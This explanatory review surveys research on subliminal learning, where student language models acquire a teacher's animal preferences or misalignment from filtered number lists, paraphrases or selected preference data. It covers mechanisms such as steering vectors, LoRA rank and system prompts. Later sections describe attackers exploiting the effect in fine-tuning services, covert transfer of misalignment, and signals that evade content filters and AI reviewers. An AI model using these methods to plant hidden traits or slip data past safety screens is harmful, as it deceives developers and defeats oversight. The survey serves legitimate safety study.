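Kim and Choi also replaced the animals with manners, using judges told to love being rude, harsh or persuasive. By the end of training, the student's description of its own manner had clearly shifted in six of 12 combinations, towards the judge's preference in four and away from it in two. A judge that loved harshness had the largest effect. It made the Qwen student more likely to describe itself as harsh, but the student's implied choices between the two descriptions changed by less than one percentage point.

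## How the student picks up the signal

A model's number lists and its answers about animals come from the same weights, so training on the lists could make a student like owls more or less. Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps explain why the student's preference tends to move towards the teacher's. If the teacher and student start from the same weights, a small enough training step towards the teacher's outputs moves the student towards the teacher, even when those outputs have nothing to do with the trait.

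### A small step towards the teacher

Suppose training changes the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ. The teacher's outputs then change by approximately JΔ, where the matrix J lists how strongly each output responds to each weight. The student still gives the original outputs, so it has to close a gap of JΔ. Gradient descent, the basic training method, changes the weights in the direction that shrinks the squared gap fastest. That direction is JᵀJΔ, where Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns swapped. To compare it with the teacher's own change, we multiply the two entry by entry and add up the results:

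⟨JᵀJΔ, Δ⟩ = ⟨JΔ, JΔ⟩ = ‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

The product is a sum of squares, so it cannot be negative.

Suppose a model has two weights and one output, with J = (1, 2), so raising the first weight by 1 raises the output by 1 and raising the second by 1 raises it by 2. If training changed the teacher's weights by Δ = (3, −1), its output rose by 3 − 2 = 1. The student learns only that its output is 1 too low, so it moves its weights in the direction (1, 2). The dot product of this direction and the teacher's change is 1 × 3 + 2 × (−1) = 1, which is positive, as the theorem requires. But the student's second weight moves in the opposite direction from the teacher's, and the student's step as a whole is almost at right angles to the teacher's.

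More varied data can correct this. On a second input with J = (1, −1), the teacher's output rose by 4, which pushes the student in the direction (4, −4). The two inputs together push it in the direction (5, −2), which is within four degrees of the teacher's own change, (3, −1). Neither input needs any connection with the trait. An input can also teach the student nothing. If the teacher had changed by (2, −1) instead, its output on the first input would have stayed the same.

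The theorem is about weights, but it also has implications for behaviour. If the teacher acquired its preference for owls in one small step of gradient descent, Δ is the direction in which that preference increases fastest. Any small step whose dot product with Δ is positive will then increase the student's preference for owls too.

Cloud and colleagues found the same effect in a small network that recognises handwritten digits. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) describes how the network has extra "ghost" outputs, which play no part in the teacher's training, alongside its outputs for the digits. The student learns only to match the teacher's ghost outputs on images of random noise. During training, it never sees a digit, a label or the teacher's digit outputs. According to Blank and colleagues, it still recognises more than half of the digits in a test, compared with 10% for guessing. Learning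 the digits changed the teacher's inner layers, which also feed the ghost outputs, so learning to match those outputs changes the student's inner layers in the same direction.

### Where real fine-tuning departs from the theorem

A language model outputs probabilities, but the student usually sees only text sampled from them. The calculation still works on average. With the usual training loss for text, the product becomes the variance of the changes in the tokens' scores, which also cannot be negative. But any one set of lists contains sampling noise, which can hide a faint trend. *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) treats the student's task as recovering the teacher's change from noisy evidence. New lists reduce the error from this noise, but further training on the same lists cannot.

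The guarantee also covers only the first step, because after that the student's weights are no longer the ones at which we calculated J. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) points out that later steps may not keep moving the student toward the teacher. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes how a bigger change in the teacher first makes the signal clearer but can eventually reduce transfer, because the student finds ways to match the teacher's outputs that have nothing to do with the trait.

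Common training methods can break the guarantee even at the first step. The optimizer Adam scales the step for each weight separately. If it doubled the second weight's step in the example above, the student would move in the direction (1, 4), and the product with (3, −1) would be −1. LoRA restricts which changes the student can make. If the student could change only its second weight, it would move in the direction (0, 2), and the product would be −2.

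The theorem does not cover the usual version of the owl experiment, in which the teacher gets its preference from an instruction in its context. The teacher's weights are then identical to the student's, so Δ is zero. The theorem makes the effect less mysterious, but it does not predict how strong the effect will be in a language model, or whether it will appear at all.

### Numbers linked to animals

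The theorem also doesn't identify which numbers in the lists matter. Zur, Loftus and colleagues proposed in *It's Owl in the Numbers* (2025) that some numbers are accidentally linked to particular animals. A model computes scores for tens of thousands of tokens from only a few thousand activations, so it cannot adjust every score independently. Raising the score of "owl" also raises the scores of some unrelated tokens, which Zur and colleagues call entangled.

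To find these numbers, they told Qwen2.5-7B to love owls, asked for its favourite animal and looked for the numbers with the highest probability. One was "087". In their account, the owl teacher writes 087 slightly more often than other models would. Training the student on the teacher's lists makes 087 more probable, which also makes "owl" more probable.

The researchers tested the link by telling the model that it loved a number instead. The prompt "You love the number 23" raised the probability that it preferred cats from 1% to 90%. Prompting with a number worked for 12 of 18 animals, while training on number lists worked for seven, and the two methods succeeded and failed with many of the same animals. For most animals, the entangled numbers also appeared more often in lists from the teacher model that loved that animal than in other lists.

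Entanglement probably explains only part of the effect. Zur and colleagues restricted a teacher based on GPT-4.1 nano to tokens with a probability above 5%, which should exclude numbers like 087. The success rate for owls fell from 60% to about 28%. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the teacher passed on a love of cats best when it always wrote its most probable token. Blank and colleagues cite work in which the effect persisted after entangled tokens were removed from the training data.

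Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues located the signal differently in *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (2025). Suppose a teacher that loves cats would write a 3 as its next digit, while teachers that love owls or dogs would write an 8 after the same text. The researchers call the 3 a divergence token. Such tokens made up about 5% to 18% of the text. The preference still transferred when students were trained only on these tokens, but little or none of it did when they were trained only on the rest.

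It makes sense that a digit every teacher would write cannot help a student distinguish a teacher that loves cats from one that loves owls. The result still shows that a small share of the text can be enough to transfer the preference, but it does not explain why a 3 in a particular place should make the student prefer cats. The researchers also found that training a single early layer of the student was enough, and that the effect is fragile. Rewording the requests for numbers mostly suppressed it, as did mixing lists from a Qwen teacher and a Gemma teacher with the same preference.

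Accidental links of some kind in the model's weights do seem to help the student pick up the signal. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) added random noise to a model's weights and used the noisy model as both teacher and student. The noise barely changed the model's own preferences, but it made the transfer from teacher to student considerably stronger. We would expect this if the student relies on accidental links, since noise creates more of them.

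### Is the signal in the frequency of the numbers or their order?

If a teacher's preference for dogs only makes certain numbers more common, the order of those numbers should not matter. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) tested this on Pythia-160M, a very small model without chat training. They fine-tuned each teacher to complete sentences such as "My favorite animal is the" with a particular animal, then collected 10,000 number lists from it. They counted how often each number came first in a list. Then they took lists written by the original model and replaced every number with one drawn at random in proportion to those counts. The new lists kept the teacher's first-number frequencies but none of its ordering.

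Across four animals and three versions of Pythia, the redrawn lists kept between 40% and 92% of the transfer. In one version, students trained on the dog teachers' real lists gave "dog" a probability of 67%, compared with 62% for those trained on the redrawn lists and 2.5% for a control. The transfer depended on which numbers were common. When the researchers randomly reassigned the frequencies among numbers of the same length, the transfer nearly vanished in five of six cases.

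The range of 40% to 92% comes from teachers that wrote only 1.0 to 1.2 numbers per list on average. Redrawing had almost no order to remove from such short lists, and it gave the student more evidence about the frequencies because the redrawn lists had about ten numbers each. With the original Pythia-160M and dogs, ten redrawn numbers per list kept 62% of the transfer, but one redrawn number kept only 29%. For twelve teachers that wrote longer lists, redrawing kept 11%. In the larger OLMo-1B models, it kept 5% to 36%.

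Earlier experiments suggest that in chat models much of the signal lies in the order of the numbers. Cloud and colleagues shuffled numbers across all the lists generated by a GPT-4.1 nano teacher, and Schrodi and colleagues did the same with Qwen and Gemma. The shuffling left the overall frequency of each number unchanged but sharply reduced the transfer. The relative importance of frequency and order therefore seems to vary between models, and a filter that corrected only the frequencies would probably miss much of the signal in chat models.

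Tang and colleagues also checked whether teacher and student need to share their starting weights. Some published Pythia models were supposed to have different starting weights from the original, but the researchers found that these models' weights had been reset to the original's at the first training step, so they trained new ones. The table gives the share of students whose preference exceeded that of every control, and the median gain among those students.

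| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same order of training data | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

Shared starting weights therefore help transfer greatly but aren't required. The theorem is consistent with this, since it only states a condition under which transfer must begin. The gains between different models were usually so small that an experiment with a few students could miss them, which may be why earlier tests mostly found nothing. The largest gains in Pythia often came after long training that also damaged the student's general language ability.

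Tang and colleagues found that a model can be a good teacher without being a good student. They took copies of Pythia-160M from different points in its original training and paired each with every other. The copy from step 85,000 could pass a love of dogs to later copies, but it acquired little from any teacher. They could predict most of the variation in transfer by giving each copy one score as a teacher and another as a student, then multiplying the two. A model that transfers a trait only weakly to itself can therefore still be an effective teacher for other models.

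The students learned to name the teacher's animal mainly when the text was about favourite animals. The animal's probability rose by 29 to 47 percentage points in those sentences, but by only about 2 after unrelated openings such as "The capital of France is".

### One direction in the activations

Blank and colleagues offer the most complete account of how the student turns digits into a preference. It relies on steering vectors, which are lists of numbers that researchers add to a model's activations to push its behaviour towards, for example, talking about cats. In their account, the instruction "You love cats" works much like a steering vector, and the student learns a similar vector from the teacher's lists.

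The researchers measured a teacher vector by running the original model on many requests for numbers, once with the cat instruction and once with a neutral one, and averaging the difference in its activations. For the student vector, they gave the neutral instruction to both the fine-tuned student and the original model and averaged the difference between their activations. As training went on, the student vector pointed more and more in the direction of the teacher vector. For a control student trained on ordinary lists, the cosine similarity with the teacher vector (1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated ones) stayed at about 0.1.

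Two vectors can point the same way without causing anything, so the researchers also added and removed them.

| Intervention | Result |
|---|---|
| Add the teacher vector to the original model while it writes lists, without the instruction | Students trained on the lists acquire the trait |
| Remove the teacher vector from the instructed teacher while it writes lists | Students acquire almost none of the trait |
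| Add the student vector to the original model while it answers questions | The model shows the trait much more often |
| Undo the student's change along the student vector | More than half of the effect disappears |

Adding a vector tests whether it is sufficient to produce a preference, and removing it tests whether it is necessary. The results were similar for program code and for a teacher fine-tuned to prefer cats. With the fine-tuned teacher, the student vector alone reproduced 58% of the student's preference, and removing it eliminated over 80%.

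The account explains how number lists that never mention cats can make a student favour cats. The vector makes a model favour cats and also happens to make certain digits slightly more likely. Filtering removes mentions of cats from the teacher's text but leaves the digits. The student can predict those digits better by learning the vector, which also makes it favour cats. When the researchers added the teacher vector to the original model at a single token position, its predictions of the teacher's numbers improved about a third as much as when they gave it the whole cat instruction.

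This also brings the instructed teacher closer to the theorem. Adding a fixed vector to the activations changes the model, just as changing the weights does, so we can repeat the calculation with the vector in place of Δ. A small step towards the steered model's outputs should push the student's activations partly along the vector. Blank and colleagues found a weak push of this kind in the training signal from cat lists. Students even learned random vectors that had no recognisable effect on behaviour, so transfer can happen without a noticeable trait.

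The same idea explains many of the failures. Raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs did not transfer, and adding the teacher vector for any of these animals to the original model never made it name that animal. Across all 16 animals, those that responded best to this steering also tended to transfer best.

Tang and colleagues question how much steering adds as a predictor. They compared 102 Pythia teachers that preferred dogs to different degrees. The strength of a teacher's preference explained 74% of the variation in how students ranked, and adding the effect of its steering vector explained only 0.3 percentage points more. But all these teachers preferred the same animal. Blank and colleagues compared different animals under nearly identical instructions, so the vector could still explain why a preference for cats transfers and one for raccoons does not.

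In this account, traits fail to transfer to a different model because a vector's accidental effects on digits are specific to one model. Blank and colleagues found that Qwen's vectors helped predict Qwen's number lists, while OLMo's vectors for the same traits made the predictions worse. A preference for cats passed from one copy of Qwen2.5-7B to another, raising the rate of "cat" from 2% to 68%. When the student was a smaller or larger Qwen2.5 model, the rate changed by between −3.7 and 0.7 percentage points.

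The vector is only part of the explanation. Adding it to Qwen did not fully reproduce the student's preference for cats, and removing it did not fully eliminate that preference. The results were also less clear after ten passes through the training data than after two. The explanation does not extend to the network that recognises digits. When Blank and colleagues allowed the student network to learn only fixed additions to its activations, it did no better than guessing.

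### Does the effect need Adam?

Adam can break the theorem's guarantee, but Blank and colleagues found that their language models needed Adam to acquire the trait. Students trained with plain gradient descent did not acquire it, even when the researchers adjusted the training so that these students predicted the numbers about as well as those trained with Adam.

The reason seems to be that a few weights in the LoRA addition have very large gradients. Under plain gradient descent, these weights receive most of the change, which outweighs the weak push along the teacher vector. Adam shrinks their steps, so the other weights have more influence. When the researchers froze the weights with the largest gradients and gave all the others equal scaling, the trait transferred. They have no deeper explanation for why this scaling matters.

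Nief and colleagues found that plain gradient descent transferred preferences about as well as their usual version of Adam, but Blank and colleagues tried and failed to reproduce this result. In Tang and colleagues' experiments with LoRA, plain gradient descent also worked about as well as Adam, but only with a learning rate (the size of the training steps) several hundred times larger. Blank and colleagues' failure may therefore come from their settings. Adam seems to make the effect easier to get, but it doesn't seem to be essential.

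### LoRA rank and the system prompt

A more serious challenge concerns LoRA. Nief and colleagues argue that subliminal learning in language models is an artifact of this method. LoRA leaves an original weight matrix W₀ fixed and learns an addition made from two thin matrices:

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

Here α sets the size of the addition, and the rank *r* is the number of columns in B and rows in A. For a matrix of 1,000 by 1,000 weights, full fine-tuning can change a million numbers independently, while LoRA at rank 8 learns only 16,000. A low rank forces the student to make broad changes that affect many outputs together.

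Nief and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on 10,000 lists at ranks from 1 to 512. For most animals that transferred, the effect was weak at very low ranks, peaked in the middle and faded at high ranks. The effect for cats was strongest at rank 8, while the effects for eagles and wolves were stronger at higher ranks. With full fine-tuning, the effect disappeared.

The effect also depended on the system prompt, a standing instruction at the start of a chatbot's context. Qwen's default begins "You are Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud", and the researchers also tried a version naming ChatGPT and OpenAI. The table shows how often students of a wolf-loving teacher named the wolf, compared with 8.9% of the time for the original model.

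| System prompt in training | System prompt in the test | Rank 2 | Rank 8 | Rank 32 | Rank 128 | Rank 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Qwen | 1.0% | 20.8% | 50.4% | 37.1% | 22.0% |
| Qwen | ChatGPT | 16.8% | 18.8% | 19.9% | 16.8% | 15.5% |
| Qwen | Empty | 11.4% | 12.9% | 12.9% | 10.8% | 10.7% |
| ChatGPT | ChatGPT | 61.0% | 97.9% | 95.7% | 36.0% | 17.9% |
| ChatGPT | Qwen | 1.0% | 0.9% | 0.7% | 0.3% | 0.6% |

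One student named the wolf 98% of the time under the ChatGPT prompt but less than 1% of the time under the Qwen prompt. The rates of 15% to 20% in the second row probably don't reflect transfer. Students trained with an empty prompt named the wolf at almost the same rates under the ChatGPT prompt, so the prompt itself may make students name the wolf more often.

The result for wolves is also an extreme case. For cats, owls and eagles, using the ChatGPT prompt in both training and testing produced little or no transfer. The training and test prompts don't have to match exactly. The researchers used the Qwen prompt to train students of a teacher that favored owls. When they moved the prompt's text into the user's message for the test, the students named the owl up to 58% of the time, compared with at most 21% when the text stayed in place.

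To see why the prompt matters, Nief and colleagues switched the LoRA addition on and off at individual tokens. Switching it on only at the word "Qwen" in the prompt restored most of the preference, and switching it off only there removed most of it. The student seems to have learned to add something to its activations at that word, mainly in the early layers, which then affects later tokens. With an empty prompt, the markers between chat turns played the same role.

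This fits the steering account better than a reader might expect from the word "artifact". At ranks below 64, a single direction in the learned addition reproduced most of the effect. The main new point in Nief and colleagues' results is that the student may apply its vector only at certain familiar tokens.

Because the effect depends on context, it is more limited but also harder to detect. A developer who fine-tunes a model with one system prompt and tests it with another could easily miss a preference that users will see under the first prompt.

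### Is "artifact" the right word?

The curve over rank depends on the learning rate. Nief and colleagues used the same learning rate for all ranks, although lower ranks need larger ones with their choice of α = *r*. *Subliminal learning happens at every rank* (Feng, 2026) reproduced their curve with that rate and then chose the best rate for each rank, after which the low ranks transferred the preference well. Rank 256 and full fine-tuning still showed no effect at any learning rate with 10,000 lists.

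The high-rank runs had too little data. With 250,000 lists, every rank that Feng tried transferred preferences for owls and dogs, and full fine-tuning came close to LoRA as the number of lists approached a million. Training 40 times on the same 10,000 lists helped the high ranks, but not as much as training twice on 25,800 different lists. This agrees with the theory that only new lists can average out the noise. The 10,000 lists, which Blank and colleagues had released, also lacked variety because every request had started from the same random state. The first number in each list had an entropy of 6.7 bits, compared with 9.6 for fresh lists. This lack of variety may have made the failure at high ranks look worse.

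Some apparent failures may also come from how the student is tested. In one of Feng's full fine-tuning runs, the probability of "cat" rose smoothly from the start, but the student never said "cat" during the first thousand steps because the sampling method discarded improbable words. Once the probability passed the cutoff, the preference seemed to appear suddenly.

Tang and colleagues found transfer in Pythia-160M under full fine-tuning with only 10,000 lists. This happened with plain gradient descent but not with Adam at any of eight learning rates, and the students that acquired the preference also became worse at predicting ordinary text. Transfer also occurs without LoRA in the network that recognises digits, whose student trains all its weights.

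"Artifact" is too strong a word if it means that the effect exists only with LoRA, but it fairly describes how much the effect's size depends on rank, learning rate, system prompt and amount of data. If an experiment finds a strong preference at rank 8, we can infer little from it about what full fine-tuning on the same lists would do.

Even an effect limited to LoRA would matter in practice, because many people fine-tune models this way. Nief and colleagues warn that attackers could exploit it, since LoRA is common in commercial fine-tuning services. Cloud and colleagues got their most consistent results by fine-tuning GPT models through OpenAI's service, and OpenAI does not disclose its method. If the service uses LoRA, its customers are exposed to the effect where it is strongest. If it uses full fine-tuning, the best-known results were not caused by LoRA.

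## Paraphrases that pass on a preference through wording alone

Most training data is prose, which gives a model much less freedom than a list of arbitrary numbers because the wording has to fit the meaning. In *You Didn't Have to Say it like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) tested whether the remaining choices are enough to pass on a preference. They gave a teacher model sentences to paraphrase, so it could choose only the wording.

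### The paraphrase experiment

The teacher and student were both copies of GPT-4.1 nano. Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote 1,000 statements unrelated to animals, such as one about microscopes magnifying small objects. The teacher was instructed to love dolphins, eagles, owls, elephants or wolves, which were already among the model's favourite animals. It then paraphrased each statement 15 or 16 times, under strict instructions to preserve the meaning and keep its own views out.

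GPT-4o-mini scored every paraphrase for fidelity from 0 to 1, and the researchers kept only those above 0.95. They also removed paraphrases containing words linked to the animal, such as "sea", "dive" and "sonar" for the dolphin, and even "sharp" and "powerful" for the eagle. They fine-tuned the student on 10,000 of the remaining paraphrases, about ten per original sentence. As in the owl experiment, a second student learned from a teacher with no instruction about animals. Each student then answered the usual 50 questions about its favourite animal, 200 times per question.

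In another version of the experiment, the sentences insulted the teacher's preferred animal, for example by calling dolphins vicious bullies. The researchers could not remove mentions of the animal from these paraphrases, but they kept the fidelity filter.

The table shows how often each model named the animal. The last column gives the difference between the two students, with its 95% confidence interval.

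| Animal and sentences | Original model | Neutral teacher's student | Animal-loving teacher's student | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphin, unrelated | 32.0% | 34.0% | 53.1% | 19.1 (12.3 to 25.9) |
| Dolphin, insulting | 31.8% | 34.4% | 52.5% | 18.1 (11.6 to 24.6) |
| Eagle, unrelated | 13.6% | 18.9% | 30.1% | 11.1 (5.4 to 16.9) |
| Eagle, insulting | 14.0% | 13.5% | 26.3% | 12.8 (7.5 to 18.1) |
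| Owl, unrelated | 12.9% | 13.4% | 16.9% | 3.6 (−1.1 to 8.2) |
| Elephant, unrelated | 6.0% | 8.8% | 11.4% | 2.6 (1.0 to 4.3) |
| Wolf, unrelated | 2.9% | 3.4% | 5.5% | 2.1 (0.3 to 4.0) |

The effect was large for dolphins and eagles, small for elephants and wolves, and not statistically significant for owls. Part of this difference comes from how popular each animal was to begin with. Compared with the neutral teacher's student, the rate rose by 56% for dolphins, 59% for eagles and 62% for wolves, although the wolf figure is very uncertain. It rose by 30% for elephants and 26% for owls.

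The preference passed on almost as well when the paraphrased text insulted the animal. A student trained on 10,000 insults to dolphins named the dolphin more often if a teacher that preferred dolphins had reworded them. The frequent mentions of dolphins don't explain this, because a student trained on a neutral teacher's paraphrases of the same insults barely changed. But the result is less dramatic than it sounds, because the insults didn't lower that second student's preference for dolphins, so the first teacher's signal had little to overcome. Gisler and colleagues suggest that hostile content might block the signal if the training pushed the student to adopt the opinions in the text, which training on paraphrases does not do.

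### Could the meaning have shifted after all?

To check whether the judge had missed paraphrases that expressed the teacher's opinion, the researchers had GPT-5-mini rescore 4,000 paraphrases from each teacher in the dolphin and eagle experiments. It rejected only 1% to 2% of those that GPT-4o-mini had accepted. For the insulting sentences, the researchers told GPT-5-mini to look for softened or reversed opinions, and then read the paraphrases it rejected.

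They found seven such cases from the dolphin-loving teacher and two from the eagle-loving one. In one, a proposal to take money away from dolphins became a proposal to spend more on them. In another, dolphins that fought violently over mates instead fought "passionately". The seven cases are about 0.3% of the accepted paraphrases in the sample. At that rate, roughly 30 of the 10,000 training examples would be affected, which seems too few to explain an 18-point rise. However, both judges were OpenAI models, and no people checked the fidelity of the paraphrases as a whole, so the paraphrases could still have a consistent slant too slight for either judge to notice.

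The unrelated sentences are better evidence, since a statement about microscopes contains no opinion of dolphins that a paraphrase could soften. Any shift in meaning would have to come from association, so Gisler and colleagues compared how often each word appeared in the two teachers' paraphrases. The dolphin-loving teacher used "wave" five times and the neutral teacher used it once, which looked suspicious, but every use suited its sentence, including one that explained the frequency of a sound.

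The biggest differences had no obvious link to the animals. The eagle-loving teacher used "decide" 29 times and "countless" 24 times, while the neutral teacher used each once. The dolphin-loving teacher used "your" 21 times, while the neutral teacher used it twice. Each source sentence supplied about ten paraphrases, so a single unusual word choice could appear many times and inflate these counts. The researchers did not test the differences for statistical significance.

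A list of words also can't rule out a hidden signal. Ranking words by the ratio of the two counts favours rare words, so it would miss a common word that became 2% more frequent, and it ignores punctuation and word order. But the counts make it unlikely that the student learned from recognisable words about the sea or the sky.

The control is also imperfect, because the animal-loving teachers had an emotional instruction in their context and the neutral teacher had none. Some of the change in wording may come from having such an instruction, regardless of which animal it names. For example, the dolphin-loving teacher also used "decide" more often than the neutral teacher, 12 times compared with two. A stricter control would be to train students on paraphrases from a teacher that loved a different animal, and check that eagle paraphrases raise the rate for eagles but not for dolphins.

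### How far the result reaches

The confidence intervals cover variation between questions, but not between training runs. Training on neutral paraphrases raised the rate for eagles by 5.3 points in one experiment and lowered it by 0.5 points in the other. The gains for elephants and wolves are smaller than 5.3 points, so they are weak evidence on their own. The gains for dolphins and eagles are much larger, and they recurred with a completely different set of sentences. In an earlier draft that used another paraphrasing instruction, preferences for dogs and flies did not transfer.

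The experiment is therefore good evidence that wording alone can carry a preference, but only for two animals in one small model. It gives no estimate of how often this happens, and it did not test harmful traits.

A separate group had obtained similar results in late 2025 with Llama-3.1-8B, using paraphrases of existing datasets of everyday requests and mathematics problems. Students named the teacher's preferred animal more often for every animal tested. When the teacher was misaligned, the share of misaligned answers rose from 0.3% to 5.5%, and to 7.1% when the group selected the paraphrases with the most divergence tokens. But the group's misalignment filter checked paraphrases only for harm and not for faithfulness to the original. A camping list that replaced "tent" with "sturdy outdoor structures" passed with a good score. Changes in meaning may therefore have caused some of the misalignment.

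Blank and colleagues also studied paraphrased data and found that a single steering vector accounted for most of the transfer, as with number lists. This suggests that a student picks up a preference from prose in much the same way as from numbers.

These results complicate the use of paraphrasing as a test or a remedy. A paraphrase replaces the original writer's choices of wording with the paraphraser's. If a developer uses a copy of the suspect model to reword that model's output, the new text could carry the same trait.

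### Signals that other models can read

Gisler and colleagues trained copies of the teacher, so their result doesn't show whether other models could pick up the same signal. If the signal depends on one model's quirks, as the one in the number lists seems to, it should affect only closely related models. If it consists of associations common in human writing, such as tweed with Britain, it should affect any capable model.

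Draganov, Bhongade and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning Across Models*, found transfer between model families when they gave the teacher more freedom. The teacher, Google's open model Gemma 3 12B, gave short answers to everyday requests, with an instruction to fill them with love for Catholicism, the United Kingdom, New York City, Joseph Stalin or Ronald Reagan. About a hundred search patterns per target removed the explicit references and many of the implicit ones. GPT-5-mini then received the name of the target and examples of how Gemma tended to hide it, and rated each remaining answer three times for any trace of approval. The researchers discarded every answer that had a rating above zero.

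The students were Gemma 3 12B itself, a smaller Gemma, Qwen3 14B and OLMo2 13B. All four began to name the target as their favourite place, leader or religion, and Qwen and OLMo seemed about as susceptible as Gemma. Training on ordinary answers did not have this effect.

These answers still had traces of meaning. In the New York data, the solution to climate change was to expand public transport, and the phrase "forging ahead" appeared often in the Stalin data. A faithful paraphrase would keep both, so the signal was not in the wording alone. The students' mistakes also suggest that associations played a part. Some students trained on the Stalin data preferred Lenin, and some trained on the British data preferred Ireland. After the strictest filtering, the Catholic data tended to produce a preference for Eastern Orthodoxy, so the filter had obscured the exact target but left the general direction.

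A commenter on the post wanted to call this "subtle generalization" and keep "subliminal learning" for effects that do not cross between models. One way to test which applies is to train a student from another model family on the paraphrases. If it also learned to prefer dolphins, the signal would probably involve associations that a careful reader could in principle find. If only copies of GPT-4.1 nano learned the preference, the signal would more likely depend on that model's quirks. The group that paraphrased existing datasets ran such a test with misalignment and found only minimal transfer from a Qwen teacher to a Llama student, and none in the other direction.

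### Choosing among texts that already exist

A dataset can also pass on a trait that no teacher wrote into it. Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data* by selecting examples from an ordinary dataset without changing their wording.

They used preference data, which is common in training chatbots. Each example has a request *p*, a preferred answer *r*⁺ and a rejected answer *r*⁻, and training makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the other. To instil a trait, the researchers wrote an instruction *s* that would produce it, such as "You really love owls". They then used a selector model to calculate how much the instruction strengthens the preference in each example:

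score = [log P(r⁺ | p, s) − log P(r⁻ | p, s)] − [log P(r⁺ | p) − log P(r⁻ | p)]

Suppose the model normally assigns the preferred answer four times the probability of the rejected one, and five times the probability when told to love owls. The example's score is log 5 − log 4, or about 0.22. Neither answer has to mention an owl. The researchers kept the examples with the highest scores and trained a student model on them, with no instruction in its context.

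Their explanation starts from an observed regularity in language models. The log-probability of an answer is roughly the dot product of two vectors, one for the instruction and one for the request and answer together:

log P(r | p, s) ≈ ⟨φ(s), ψ(p, r)⟩

The vectors have around 10,000 entries, which is very few compared with the number of possible texts. If we write φ(∅) for the vector without an instruction, the score becomes

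score ≈ ⟨φ(s) − φ(∅), ψ(p, r⁺) − ψ(p, r⁻)⟩

The first vector is the direction in which the instruction pushes the model. The second is the direction in which the example pushes it during training. A positive score means that the two vectors point partly the same way.

Almost any example will, by chance, push the student slightly towards or away from the owl direction. Suppose each selected example pushes it by 0.02 towards owls and by about 1 in some unrelated direction. The owl push is negligible in a single example. Over 10,000 examples, however, the owl pushes add up to 200, while the unrelated pushes, if they are independent and random, largely cancel and leave a total of about 100. The student therefore moves mainly towards owls.

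Most real datasets teach a particular style of answer, so their examples do not push a model in independent directions. Aden-Ali and colleagues give this as one reason selection works less well on datasets with only one answer per request. Comparing two answers to the same request gives more varied directions.

The same calculation applies to text that a teacher writes. If the teacher has the instruction s in its context, the average of log P(r | p, s) − log P(r | p) over its answers r is a KL divergence, which cannot be negative. Its number lists and paraphrases therefore lean towards the instruction on average, even if no one selects among them.

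Shetty (2026), in the lecture *Subliminal Effects in Your Data and the Theory Behind Them*, described the tests, in which researchers used OLMo2-7B-Instruct to select the top tenth of Tulu 2.5, a public preference dataset. For the animal tests, they removed every example that mentioned the animal. A student trained on the remaining data could bring up elephants where they did not belong, as in an answer about personal budgets that likened a large unexpected bill to an elephant in the bushes. Other students learned to answer like a despotic ruler, or to answer in a foreign language from data entirely in English.

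Several of these effects carried over to students from other model families. The theory allows for this only if different models share roughly the same vectors ψ for requests and answers, an extra assumption that Syla and Li (2026) state explicitly in lecture notes also titled *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*. The formal theorem does not cover this case, because it assumes that the selector is close to the student's starting model. The shared-vector assumption also can't hold equally well for all text, because owl numbers from a GPT model did not affect Qwen. The vectors are probably more similar for prose, where models have learned many of the same associations, than for arbitrary numbers.

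Selection can change the meaning of a dataset as well as its wording, because it biases which texts the student sees even though each text keeps its meaning. It might favour answers about gardens or answers with a warmer tone, and a reader could notice this by comparing the selected examples with the rest. The experiment is therefore closer to the slanted loan summaries than to the faithful paraphrases.

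### Rewording that helps a model learn

A student model's sensitivity to wording can also be useful. In *Shape of Thought*, Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model would learn more from correct solutions written by people if they sounded more like a model's own writing. They had the larger Gemma-2-27B paraphrase human solutions to mathematics problems without adding details, then fine-tuned smaller Gemma models on either the originals or the paraphrases.

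| Student and test | Original human solutions | Paraphrased solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, mathematics | 17% | 20% |
| Gemma-2-9B, mathematics | 30% | 37% |
| Gemma-2-2B, programming | 22% | 28% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, programming | 40% | 45% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, programming | 28% | 46% |

The paraphrases were only slightly easier for the base model to predict. Its perplexity, the effective number of tokens it was choosing between, fell from 3.996 to 3.873, a reduction of about 0.05 bits per token. One plausible explanation for the better results is that the student had less unfamiliar style to learn and could change more in response to the reasoning.

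Some of the gains are more convincing than others. The mathematics test had 500 problems, so a gain of 3 percentage points is only 15 problems. The figures are also the best accuracy reached during training. The larger model may have made some solutions clearer, even though it was told not to add new details. In programming, the Llama and Qwen students also learned more from Gemma's paraphrases, which suggests that the benefit does not depend on quirks specific to one model.

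Chandra and colleagues also trained students on incorrect solutions written by Gemma-2-27B. The students often learned more from these than from correct human solutions, partly because many steps in the incorrect solutions were right. When every solution was thoroughly flawed, the 2-billion-parameter student's accuracy fell to 8%, so a familiar style could not make up for bad reasoning.

Developers thus have a practical reason to let models rewrite their training data. But if the rewriting model has an unwanted trait, the rewriting can pass that trait to the student model.

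### The limits of filtering by content

In October 2026, Anthropic reported that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned. Most filters judge each text separately, and the texts that remained in the experiments above were largely harmless when read that way. A stricter filter can remove more associations, as the Catholic data showed, but it also discards more good text. Even a strict filter has nothing to remove if the signal is a slight change in how often the writer chooses one of two equally good words.

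Reading many examples together works better, though not reliably. In a test described under the post on transfer between models, Claude Opus 4.5 read the post, with the target's name blacked out, and up to 1,000 examples from each of the five datasets. It identified New York, Stalin and the United Kingdom but missed Catholicism and Reagan. Draganov and colleagues had tried the three easier datasets with a more realistic prompt, which said only that the data might be poisoned. Claude recognised Stalin and got the other two wrong.

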